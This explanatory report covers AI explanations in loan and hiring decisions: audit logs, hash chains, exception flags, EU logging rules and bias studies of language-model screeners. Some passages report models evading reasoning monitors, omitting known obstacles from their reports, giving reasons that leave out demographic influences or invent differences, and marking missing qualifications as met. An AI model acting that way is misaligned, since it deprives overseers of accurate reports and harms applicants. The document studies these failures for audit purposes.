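- **Changing related inputs together.** For images, Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares, because the surrounding pixels give away most of what a single missing pixel contained. A lender could likewise change age and length of credit history as a pair, but it would then get one score for both.
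- **Suitable test data.** One of the image sets that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used has plain black backgrounds, so that a blacked-out area looks normal. Loan applications have no equivalent of an empty background.

Testers can also repeat a test with different replacements. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) does this, arguing that no single treatment of missing inputs fully captures a model's behaviour. If late payments rank highest under every reasonable treatment, the finding probably isn't an artefact of one of them.

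### What an auditor can learn from scores alone

So far, the person calculating the scores has been trying to get them right, but a company that supplies a model may prefer explanations that make the model look fair. Slack and colleagues (2020) and Bordt and colleagues (2022), among others, have shown that suppliers can manipulate these explanations. According to Sarpong and Commey, such manipulation can produce almost any pattern of feature scores while barely changing the model's predictions.

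A supplier can produce a misleading report without tampering with the model. Suppose the second lender's policy, like the first one's, tells staff to disregard old late payments, but its model counts them. The lender could choose a baseline applicant who also has late payments. Its report on Reyes would then show 50 points for income and 0 for late payments, and the points would still correctly add up to the difference between her score and the baseline's. Shanklin and colleagues, citing Bordt and colleagues, note that such ambiguity lets providers choose explanations that are hard to contest.

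An auditor who receives only the scores cannot detect this. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who reports attributions to state the assumptions behind them, and knowing the baseline would expose the problem in Reyes's case. But a dishonest supplier could misstate the baseline or calculate the scores on a model it doesn't use, so the auditor needs to be able to run the model that made the decision. Entering Reyes's application without the late payments would lower her score from 70 to 30, whichever baseline the lender chose.

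## What do audit logs and exception flags prove?

An auditor who wants to rerun Reyes's application without the late payments needs to know exactly what the model received the first time. A good audit log can show this, as well as who approved the refusal and whether anyone has changed the record since. But it cannot show which part of the file caused the refusal, although log designers sometimes describe logs as if they could.

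### Four facts about a document

Here is an invented log for Reyes's first application, the one that a language model assessed:

| Time | Event | What the log stores | Who or what produced the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Search | Payslip, bank statement pages 1 and 2, credit report, lending policy | Code |
| 10:14:03 | Model input | Payslip, bank statement page 2, credit report, lending policy | Code |
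| 10:14:09 | Model output | "Denied", "insufficient income", link to bank statement page 2 | The model |
| 10:14:09 | Flags | None | Code |
| 10:20:41 | Review | Refusal confirmed | A loan officer |

An auditor can use this log to learn whether the search software fetched each document, whether the document reached the model's input, and whether the model cited it. The log does not record whether the document influenced the output.

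| Document | Fetched | In the input | Cited | Influenced the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Bank statement, page 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bank statement, page 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Credit report | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Lending policy | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |

The log rules out page 1 as a cause of the refusal, because the model never received it. The log can't show whether the other documents played a part, because their entries would be the same whatever caused the refusal.

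Even the difference between the first two columns is easy to overlook. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard for recording the evidence behind AI answers, and they report a fault in a system that their own organisation develops. After each search, code had to fit the fetched text into the model's input. In 118 of 221 selected cases, the passage containing the right answer dropped out at this step. A log that covered only the searches would have given the impression that the model had the evidence. Once the developers repaired the code, the passage reached the model in all 221 cases. (These were selected cases, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.)

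Many real logs contain less than the invented log. For example, OpenTelemetry's draft standard makes storing the full input optional, and an operator who doesn't store it may be unable to fill in the second column at all.

### How a hash chain works

A log is weak evidence if the lender can rewrite it undetected after Reyes complains. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

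The software includes each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h₁ = SHA-256(starting word + entry 1)

h₂ = SHA-256(h₁ + entry 2)

h₃ = SHA-256(h₂ + entry 3)

Suppose the model had written "late payments" in entry 3, and someone at the lender later changes this to "insufficient income":

1. The auditor recalculates h₃ from the altered entry and gets a number that doesn't match the stored one.
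2. If the culprit has replaced the stored h₃ as well, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose hash depends on the old h₃.
3. To hide the change completely, the culprit has to recalculate every hash from entry 3 to the end of the log.

Anyone who controls the storage can do the last step. The usual defence is to deposit the latest hash somewhere the lender cannot edit, such as an independent timestamping service. An auditor can then compare the last hash in the chain with the deposited copy.

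The deposited copy also protects against someone cutting entries off the end of the log. After such a cut, the remaining entries in a plain chain still match each other, so an auditor needs an outside record of where the chain should end to detect it. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated it, which is true of a plain chain only if the auditor has that record.

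With these precautions, the chain proves that the log contained "insufficient income" when the lender made the decision, and that nobody substituted a safer reason later. This helps Reyes if she disputes the refusal. But if the model based its decision on the late payments and wrote "insufficient income" anyway, the chain preserves the false reason as securely as a true one. Ozturk and Aydiner call this the difference between the integrity of a record and the truth of an answer.

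### Two designs for an audit trail

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 covers a model's whole life rather than single decisions. Their software records events such as training runs, evaluations, deployments and settings changes. People add approvals, waivers and attestations (formal statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete), each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. Because a waiver is a separate type of event, an auditor can tell a waived requirement from one that was met, a distinction that hiring records can lose.

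Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that is unsuitable for the customer's income. The audit trail would show which version of the model was running, which instructions and retrieval settings it had, and who approved its release. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why this customer got bad advice. The researchers write that audit trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

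Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, extended this work in July with software that starts from a single conclusion. It has six types of event:

- a source document or dataset
- a retrieval, which selects material from the sources
- a transformation of data, such as adding up monthly deposits
- an inference, meaning a model's output
- a decision
- an attestation, in which a person signs off on an earlier event

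Each event links to the earlier events it depends on. In Reyes's case, the decision would link to the model's output, the output to the retrieval, and the retrieval to the documents. A reviewer who selects the refusal gets all the upstream events in order, and the result of the hash check. Nakrani calls these upstream events the conclusion's "provenance", a word also used for whether a claim came from the documents or from the model's memory.

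The code that connects AuditWeave to the lender's system supplies these links, and AuditWeave doesn't examine the model to find them. A link from the refusal to the credit report therefore means that the system passed the report along, and the link would be the same whether the late payments decided the outcome or had no effect. If the model used a minimum it learned in training, no source event would exist for that figure, and the reviewer would see a chain of evidence that looked complete but left the figure out.

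A stored hash can prove which version of a document the system recorded as a source, but nobody has tested whether that document informed the decision. Nakrani therefore overstates what the hash can do when he writes that storing it lets the trail prove which exact bytes informed a decision. Elsewhere the paper is more careful and explicitly assumes that the software records events honestly.

Within those limits, the design works and is fast. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change, as the mathematics implies. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds, so computing time is not a good reason for a lender to leave its log unprotected.

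### When the model writes the audit panel

Some products have an "audit" screen that shows a model's account of its own decisions. Khan, Ali and Huang built one for SpotMe, an experimental browser assistant described in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026). SpotMe monitors the user's screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decides whether SpotMe should stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or help directly.

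In one scenario, a user looking at a chart says "70%" when the chart shows 35%, and SpotMe corrects the figure. The audit panel then lists the chart, the spoken number and the cursor position as evidence, an uncorrected mistake as the consequence of staying silent, and the strength of the evidence as the reason for helping directly. This text apparently comes from the model's structured output. Khan and colleagues describe it as an account for users rather than a trace of the model's internal reasoning.

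All 16 people who tried SpotMe agreed that these explanations helped them understand why it intervened, with an average rating of 6.5 out of 7. But five questioned how SpotMe had inferred what they wanted or needed from what it sensed. One read an entry that treated her behaviour as a sign of confusion and asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" The ratings measure how plausible people found the explanations, not whether the cursor, which the panel lists as evidence, affected the decision.

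SpotMe's controls would make that easy to test. When a user switches off mouse and keyboard tracking, code removes that information before the model receives its input. A tester could save one 30-second stretch of activity, run it through the model with and without the mouse data, and compare the decisions. Khan and colleagues instead studied what people understood and wanted to control.

The panel is more reliable when it reports limits set by the user. Users can forbid certain kinds of help, and code enforces these limits on whatever the model decides. The code logs both the action the model selected and what the settings allowed. If the model selected help and the code blocked it, the log identifies the real cause of the silence. But when the model itself selects silence and gives the reason "the evidence was weak", the user has only the model's own statement as support for that reason.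 An audit screen that shows both kinds of explanation in the same typeface makes them hard to tell apart.

### What a log must keep for a later test

If Reyes challenges her refusal six months later, a tester will want to delete the late payments and run the model again. Most logs don't contain enough information to do this.

| What to keep | Why the tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including the instructions and the order of the documents | The test changes one item and holds everything else fixed |
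| The version of the model | The provider may have updated the model since |
| The settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when choosing words | Different settings can produce a different decision |
| The results from tools, such as the credit bureau's reply | A new request may return different data |

The example software from Ojewale and colleagues stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a copy of Reyes's application from elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the application from the hash. Ojewale and colleagues advise storing as little personal text as possible, with good reason, since full logs of loan applications would be a serious privacy risk. Their design also allows the trail to point to fuller records with stricter access controls. A lender that wants to be able to test its decisions needs those records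 too.

Even with a complete record, rerunning the model may not produce the same answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite two measurements of this. In the first, Atil and colleagues (2024) configured five models to give repeatable output and still found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. In the second, He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable next word, and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change how the hardware rounds its sums. When the researchers switched to routines that avoid this, all 1,000 texts were identical.

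Eighty different texts may contain far fewer than eighty different decisions, since a model can word the same denial in many ways. But variation in the decision itself can easily mislead a tester. Suppose the model refuses Reyes's unchanged file 80% of the time. A tester who runs the original and an edited version once each has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of seeing a refusal followed by an approval, even if the edit has no effect. With 30 runs of each version, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20 percentage points between the two refusal rates.

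Repeated runs measure how the system tends to treat Reyes's file, but they can't always show what caused her actual refusal. Suppose late payments never help an applicant, and deleting them from her file lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 10%. Then 70 of every 80 refusals depended on the late payments, so hers very probably did too. If the rate falls only to 50%, 30 of every 80 refusals depended on them, and more runs can't establish whether hers was one of those.

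### Who raises an exception flag

A lender can have its system flag cases that need attention instead of waiting for a complaint. How strongly a flag counts as evidence depends heavily on what triggered it.

| Raised by | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The payslip and the bank statement show different pay | Covers only problems that someone anticipated |
| A separate checker | A second model finds that the cited page contradicts the stated reason | Makes its own mistakes in reading |
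| The deciding model | "The credit report did not load, so I could not check it" | The model may leave the problem out |

A flag from a fixed rule is the easiest to verify, because an auditor can read the rule, run it on the same data and get the same result. A flag from the model that made the decision is generated text, like the reasons it gives, and an auditor cannot assume that the model will report every problem it encounters. The same caution applies when the model states its confidence or declines to decide (abstention).

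A separate checker avoids relying on the deciding model's own report, but it can fail badly. Ozturk and Aydiner used constructed examples to test whether two automatic measures could distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. Both measures had an AUROC of 0.008, so they ranked the pairs backwards more than 99% of the time.

One of the measures compared words, which probably explains its result. "Reyes takes home $3,900" and "Reyes takes home $2,900" use nearly the same words, so the contradicting passage looks like strong support and a passage about something else looks like weak support. Someone could in principle reverse a score that is so consistently wrong, but a lender that installed this checker as designed would get the least warning when the evidence directly contradicted the decision.

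Some monitors read the deciding model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the model's own behaviour can interfere with this check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on the two models, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests.

### The flag that never appears

Exception flags can fail in two ways. The first is that a problem exists and no flag appears.

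OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The fact that instructions helped suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacles but didn't. OpenAI also calls them "known obstacles" in its summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Whether this counts as deception matters little to a loan officer, who sees no warning either way. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If it reports problems more carefully when it recognises a test, omissions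 could be more common in ordinary work than in testing.

The same failure could easily occur in a loan decision, though these tests didn't include any. Suppose the request for Reyes's credit report fails and the model decides without it. The screen shows "denied" and "insufficient income", but not that part of the file was missing. Ordinary code would normally log the failed request, though, and the lender could add a rule that raises a flag whenever a request fails, whatever the model writes.

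The log is just as useful when a model claims to have done a check it never ran. If the output states that the employer confirmed Reyes's salary and the log shows no contact with the employer, the claim is false, provided that every outside request goes through the logging code. This is one of the few cases in which a log alone can refute part of a model's explanation. OpenAI checks for related behaviour before release, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a broken search tool among the tests of whether the model deceives users.

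Software can also hide the fact that evidence is missing by filling the gap with a default. If the credit report fails to load and the code records "late payments: 0", later checks will treat Reyes as having a clean record. Ozturk and Aydiner's standard requires a value that the system could not obtain to stay marked as unavailable, with a reason, and forbids replacing it with a zero or an invented confidence score. The standard also separates a model's declared confidence from the confidence that the recorded evidence justifies, and requires the difference to be stored. Ozturk and Aydiner caution that specifying these requirements does not show that their own system meets them.

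An empty list of flags can mean that there was no problem, that the check missed one, or that the check never ran. SpotMe's silence was similarly ambiguous. Three users took it for a delay or thought SpotMe was waiting for a question, until they saw entries recording its decisions not to speak. A lender can show which checks ran by logging all of them, including those that found nothing, but the log won't show whether a check missed a problem.

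A tester can estimate how often flags go missing by planting problems and measuring the share that produce no flag. For example, the tester could remove Reyes's payslip, change the deposit on page 2 so that it conflicts with the payslip, or make the credit request fail. Each of these should produce a flag. The estimate applies only to the kinds of problem the tester thought to plant.

### The flag that changes nothing

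In the second failure, the flag appears but doesn't affect what happens next. For example, Qwen2.5-14B warned that a date in a source looked wrong, then gave that date as its answer. Similarly, a loan system might deny an application and then note that the income figures conflict.

A flag that comes after "denied" cannot have affected that decision, because the model had already written the decision. The conflict between the two documents may have affected it, because the model had both from the start. If a tester removes the conflict and the denial becomes an approval, the tester has learned that the conflict mattered, but not whether the flag did. Testing the flag requires keeping the file the same and changing only whether the flag appears.

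A flag that doesn't affect the model's decision can still be useful to the people reviewing the file. Fannie Mae's flags, for instance, are designed not to change the system's recommendation. Their value depends entirely on whether someone investigates, which can be tested by comparing how staff handle similar files with and without a flag. The log can help by recording who cleared each flag, when, and on what grounds. If someone clears a conflict between two documents four seconds after opening the file, they probably didn't read them.

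Code can also ensure that a flag has some effect. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a high-risk setting might require an approval in the log before anyone can deploy a model. A lender could similarly block an individual loan refusal until a named person has dealt with every open flag. This guarantees an extra step, but a hurried reviewer can still approve everything.

### What the EU's logging rule requires

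The European Union's AI Act will make logging compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that select or evaluate job applicants and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. Article 12 requires such systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

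- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people biometrically, such as by their faces. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for hiring or credit systems, and it doesn't require a log to show which information influenced a decision, so the invented log for Reyes might well be sufficient.

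The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

Other articles of the Act require organisations to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, and banks to keep them with their existing financial records. None of these rules requires a lender to store the exact input, so a lender could comply and still be unable to rerun Reyes's application with the late payments removed.

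## Can the reasons given in AI hiring be trusted?

Unlike US lenders, who must tell people why they refused them credit, US employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected an applicant. The reasons AI screening tools generate are mostly for recruiters, so applicants rarely get a chance to dispute them.

Researchers have tested the reasons models give by changing details in résumés and running the models again. The models showed small preferences for some groups, which they almost never mentioned, and gave some reasons that anyone with the résumé could see were false. But they also cited many of the factors that influenced them most.

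### From a résumé to a stated reason

Suppose Dana Reyes also applies for a software engineering job. The posting requires three years of experience, SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. The employer's screening tool gives a language model the posting, her résumé and the screening rules, and prompts it for a score out of 100, a label and a reason. The model returns 48, "reject" and "no SQL experience".

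The recruiter can see all three, but Reyes gets a short rejection email or hears nothing. Neither sees what the model would have written about the same résumé under a different name. The recruiter formally makes the decision, but the score affects which applications the recruiter opens, and people who review biased recommendations tend to follow them.

The reason "no SQL experience" can mislead a recruiter in two ways. The candidate's résumé might mention SQL, which would make the reason false. Or the résumé might really lack SQL, but the model might not have rejected her for that if her name had been different. The recruiter can catch the first problem by reading the résumé, but finding the second requires a counterfactual test.

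### The same résumé under another name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real IT résumés to suggest that a candidate was Black or White, male or female, and asked models whether to interview the person. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

With a bare prompt, interview rates were nearly equal for Black and White candidates and for women and men. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. When three commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top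 10% of candidates.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the demographic signal flipped its decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge the signal in any of those cases.

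Removing names would not solve the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The colleges might differ in prestige as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks also tested the cause from inside four open models. They found the direction, u, in which a model's activations differ between Black and White candidates or between men and women. They then moved every activation, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

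v after editing = v − (v · u − b) × u

This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1, including the gaps between colleges. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race and gender was driving the decisions. The edit also makes the written reasons more accurate without changing how the models write them, because once race no longer affects the decisions, leaving it out no longer makes a reason incomplete.

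### Searching for influences nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to look for race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search and applied it to hiring, loans and university admissions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The search works as follows:

1. Software groups similar applications and picks 30 representative ones.
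2. A language model reads these 30 and suggests features that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It doesn't see any decisions.
3. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks the pairs and discards features whose edits change too much else.
4. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
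5. A statistical test checks whether the feature shifts decisions in one direction.
6. A language model checks whether the reasoning cited the feature in the pairs where the decision flipped. If it did so in more than 30% of them, the researchers don't count the feature as unmentioned.

Two loan applications from an applicant named Miguel Garcia differed only in one sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, and its response cited debts that were too high for his income. It approved the other, and that response cited creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Neither response mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often.

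In another pair, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, writing that the income was implausibly high for a janitor and suggested fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. The suspicion in the rejection was reasonable, so a loan officer checking it against the file would find nothing wrong, even though the model applied this scrutiny to only one version of the application.

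### Telling an influence from chance

Because a model's answers can vary by chance, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether flips lean in one direction. For Claude Sonnet 4 and ethnicity in loan applications, the published effect size and significance level imply roughly these counts:

| Decisions on the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision on both | 1,340 |
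| Approved only the minority applicant | 120 |
| Approved only the majority applicant | 30 |
| Total | 1,490 |

effect = (120 − 30) ÷ 1,490 = 6.0 percentage points

McNemar's statistic = (120 − 30)² ÷ (120 + 30) = 54

If ethnicity made no difference, the 150 flips would split about evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and almost never reach 54. The researchers also set a stricter standard than 5%, because testing a hundred features at that level would make a few seem to matter by chance.

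The same counts help in judging the 30% threshold. Of the 150 flips, 30 favoured majority applicants. Chance probably produced about 30 in the other direction too, which leaves about 90 due to ethnicity. A model that cited ethnicity every time it mattered would cite it in about 60% of flipped pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 cited it in 1.7%, so chance flips cannot explain why it mentioned ethnicity so rarely.

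The evidence on religion is weaker. The published figures imply about 350 flips, only about 90 of them due to religion. Even a model that cited religion every time it mattered might have done so in only a quarter of the flipped pairs, and the 30% rule would have wrongly classified it as not disclosing religion's influence. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, so it probably left religion out in at least half of the cases where it mattered, but not in nearly all of them.

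### What moved the decisions

The table summarises the effects that passed the statistical test and that the models rarely cited. Where several versions of a feature passed, it gives the range.

| Task | Who or what the models favoured | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
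| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

Most effects were around 3 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. In the hiring task, they were smaller than the 6 to 12 points Karvonen and Marks reported, which fits their finding that written reasoning can shrink the gaps. An effect of 3 points changes the outcome for about 30 of every 1,000 applicants.

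Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for this. They tested hiring only for software engineering jobs, so they can't say whether models would favour women applying to be nurses.

They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for clear English more easily than one for a religion. The preference for Spanish speakers is hard to classify because the job didn't require Spanish, but an employer might still value it. In a follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests the models may have been responding partly to ethnicity, although the follow-up used only 200 pairs per language and none of the effects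 passed the full test.

### Influences the models did mention

The table leaves out many influences because the models cited them. In the hiring task, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 on 90 features. They excluded 14 because the model routinely cited them in its ordinary reasoning, and another 45 because it cited them when its decision flipped. Of the rest, 25 had no reliable effect, which left six.

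Some of the excluded influences, which the models did mention, were much larger than the unmentioned ones. Living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20 points and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18, and the models cited both every time a decision flipped. English proficiency made a difference of 21.5 points in a hiring test and appeared in 79% of the reasoning. Anyone reading the reasons would have learned about some of the strongest influences on these decisions, but not about gender or race, which employers have the least right to use.

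The method also misses false denials. If a model writes that an applicant's background is irrelevant, the researchers count the background as mentioned, even if it affected the decision. A false denial is worse than an omission because it gives a reviewer a reason to stop looking. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast often described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". It had no unmentioned influences in the admissions task, the fewest of any model, but this partly reflects how freely it commented on demographics.

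The search seems fairly reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference, and the search detected 34 of 40 of these instructions. It also correctly excluded all 40 cases in which the model was instructed to state its preference openly. Training a model to reason made no clear difference to how many influences went unmentioned. In the loan task, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had three, as did a conventional model built from the same base.

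### Do screeners respond to qualifications?

A reason such as "no SQL experience" can be faithful only if SQL affects the model's decision. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether qualifications affect models' decisions, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and one to three more. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the share of pairs in which the model chose the more qualified candidate. The ranges cover results for résumés written by two different models.

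| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The stronger models clearly respond to qualifications. When they failed, they usually declined to choose rather than picked the weaker candidate. Scores fell by an average of 9 points on real résumés from an online forum, so the figures in the table are probably too high. Small differences matter most in practice, since a popular job may attract hundreds of applicants with similar qualifications.

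Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in signals of race or gender. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models picked a candidate in more than 10% of pairs. Some models acknowledged that the two were equally qualified and then invented a difference, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When they had to choose, most models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

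An undisclosed preference can affect a hiring decision most when two candidates are nearly equal. Even a slight preference for one group can then determine who is chosen, and the model will still have to give a reason that sounds like a qualification.

### Justifications that contradict the résumé

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, examined how the form of the output affects what a recruiter learns. They created 210 résumés for 14 jobs by adding and removing qualifications, and tested four open models. They compared six kinds of output:

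- a decision to shortlist or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear
- a choice between two candidates
- a ranking of four candidates

Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A recruiter who saw only "shortlist" would have no sign that the qualifications were missing.

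The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of missing required qualifications. A checklist looks more informative because it gives a separate finding for each requirement, but if Reyes's résumé didn't mention SQL, a model with a detection rate as low as MiniMax-M3's could easily mark SQL as present.

When choosing between two candidates, all four models favoured whichever résumé came second. Two of them picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. A recruiter given a reason such as "stronger database experience" would not know from it that swapping the two résumés could have changed the result.

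Roy and colleagues then checked how improper requests to change a decision affected the justifications. They compared the model's output with and without the request in 2,191 cases where the original decision differed from the one requested. The request reversed the decision in 93 cases, and in all 93 the justification had a new fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met. Of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, only 8 had new faults.

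The 93 out of 93 result is less surprising than it looks, because the résumé and the hiring rules hadn't changed and the model could hardly justify the opposite decision without contradicting one of them. The result is still useful because it means someone without access to the model has a good chance of spotting an improper reversal by comparing the justification with the résumé and the rules.

However, that check wouldn't catch the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The janitor's rejection, for example, was fully consistent with his file. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether justifications agree with the evidence, not whether they reflect the model's internal reasoning.

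### "Met" and "waived"

Sometimes a person has the authority to make an exception. Suppose a senior manager decides that Reyes can learn SQL on the job and tells the system to waive the requirement. An accurate record would state that she did not meet the requirement, that the manager waived it, and why. If the model instead writes "SQL: met", Reyes is still shortlisted, but the record is false.

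The false entry can do damage later. Her new team might give her database work that she can't do. Another applicant, rejected for lacking SQL, might ask whether the employer applied the rule equally, and an auditor would find no sign of the exception. If the model marks waived requirements as met, the auditor also can't tell authorised exceptions from mistakes or successful manipulation.

Roy and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate records of the original evidence, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues designed already stores waivers as separate entries.

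### Why one study found little name bias

Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names, which seems to conflict with the other studies. They gave each résumé 80 different names and compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are constitutionally protected groups, to other surnames. Neither scores nor shortlisting differed significantly between the groups. A parallel study with US surnames also found no overall bias.

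Scores for the same résumé sometimes differed sharply between names. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. But the researchers picked such examples after seeing the scores, and some differences went in the opposite direction. With so many names, a few large gaps are likely even if a model has no consistent preference for a group.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

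- **Context.** Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias with simple prompts. Their gaps appeared when they added a company description or told the model to be highly selective.
- **Names.** Preferences about caste in India needn't match preferences about race in the United States, and a surname may be a weaker signal than a full name with pronouns.
- **Models.** None of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested appears in the other studies, and preferences vary from model to model. GPT-5, for example, showed little preference when Castleman and colleagues forced it to choose.
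- **Sample size.** Arcuschin and colleagues typically needed 1,000 to 2,000 pairs to detect an effect of 4 or 5 points reliably.

The context probably matters a great deal, since Karvonen and Marks changed it while keeping the models and résumés the same. So an employer can't rely on a clean result from someone else's prompt. It has to test the system with its own job posting, company description and instructions, and test again when any of them changes.

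### What the law makes visible

US law gives applicants several ways to challenge AI screening, but most concern who gets selected or what the employer discloses. A court may examine whether a stated reason is true if an applicant alleges intentional discrimination, because a false reason can be evidence of a hidden motive. The best-known case against an AI screening company focuses on outcomes instead.

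**Mobley v. Workday.** Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

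Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that by November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs wanted to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to reject the class actions and break up the age group. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

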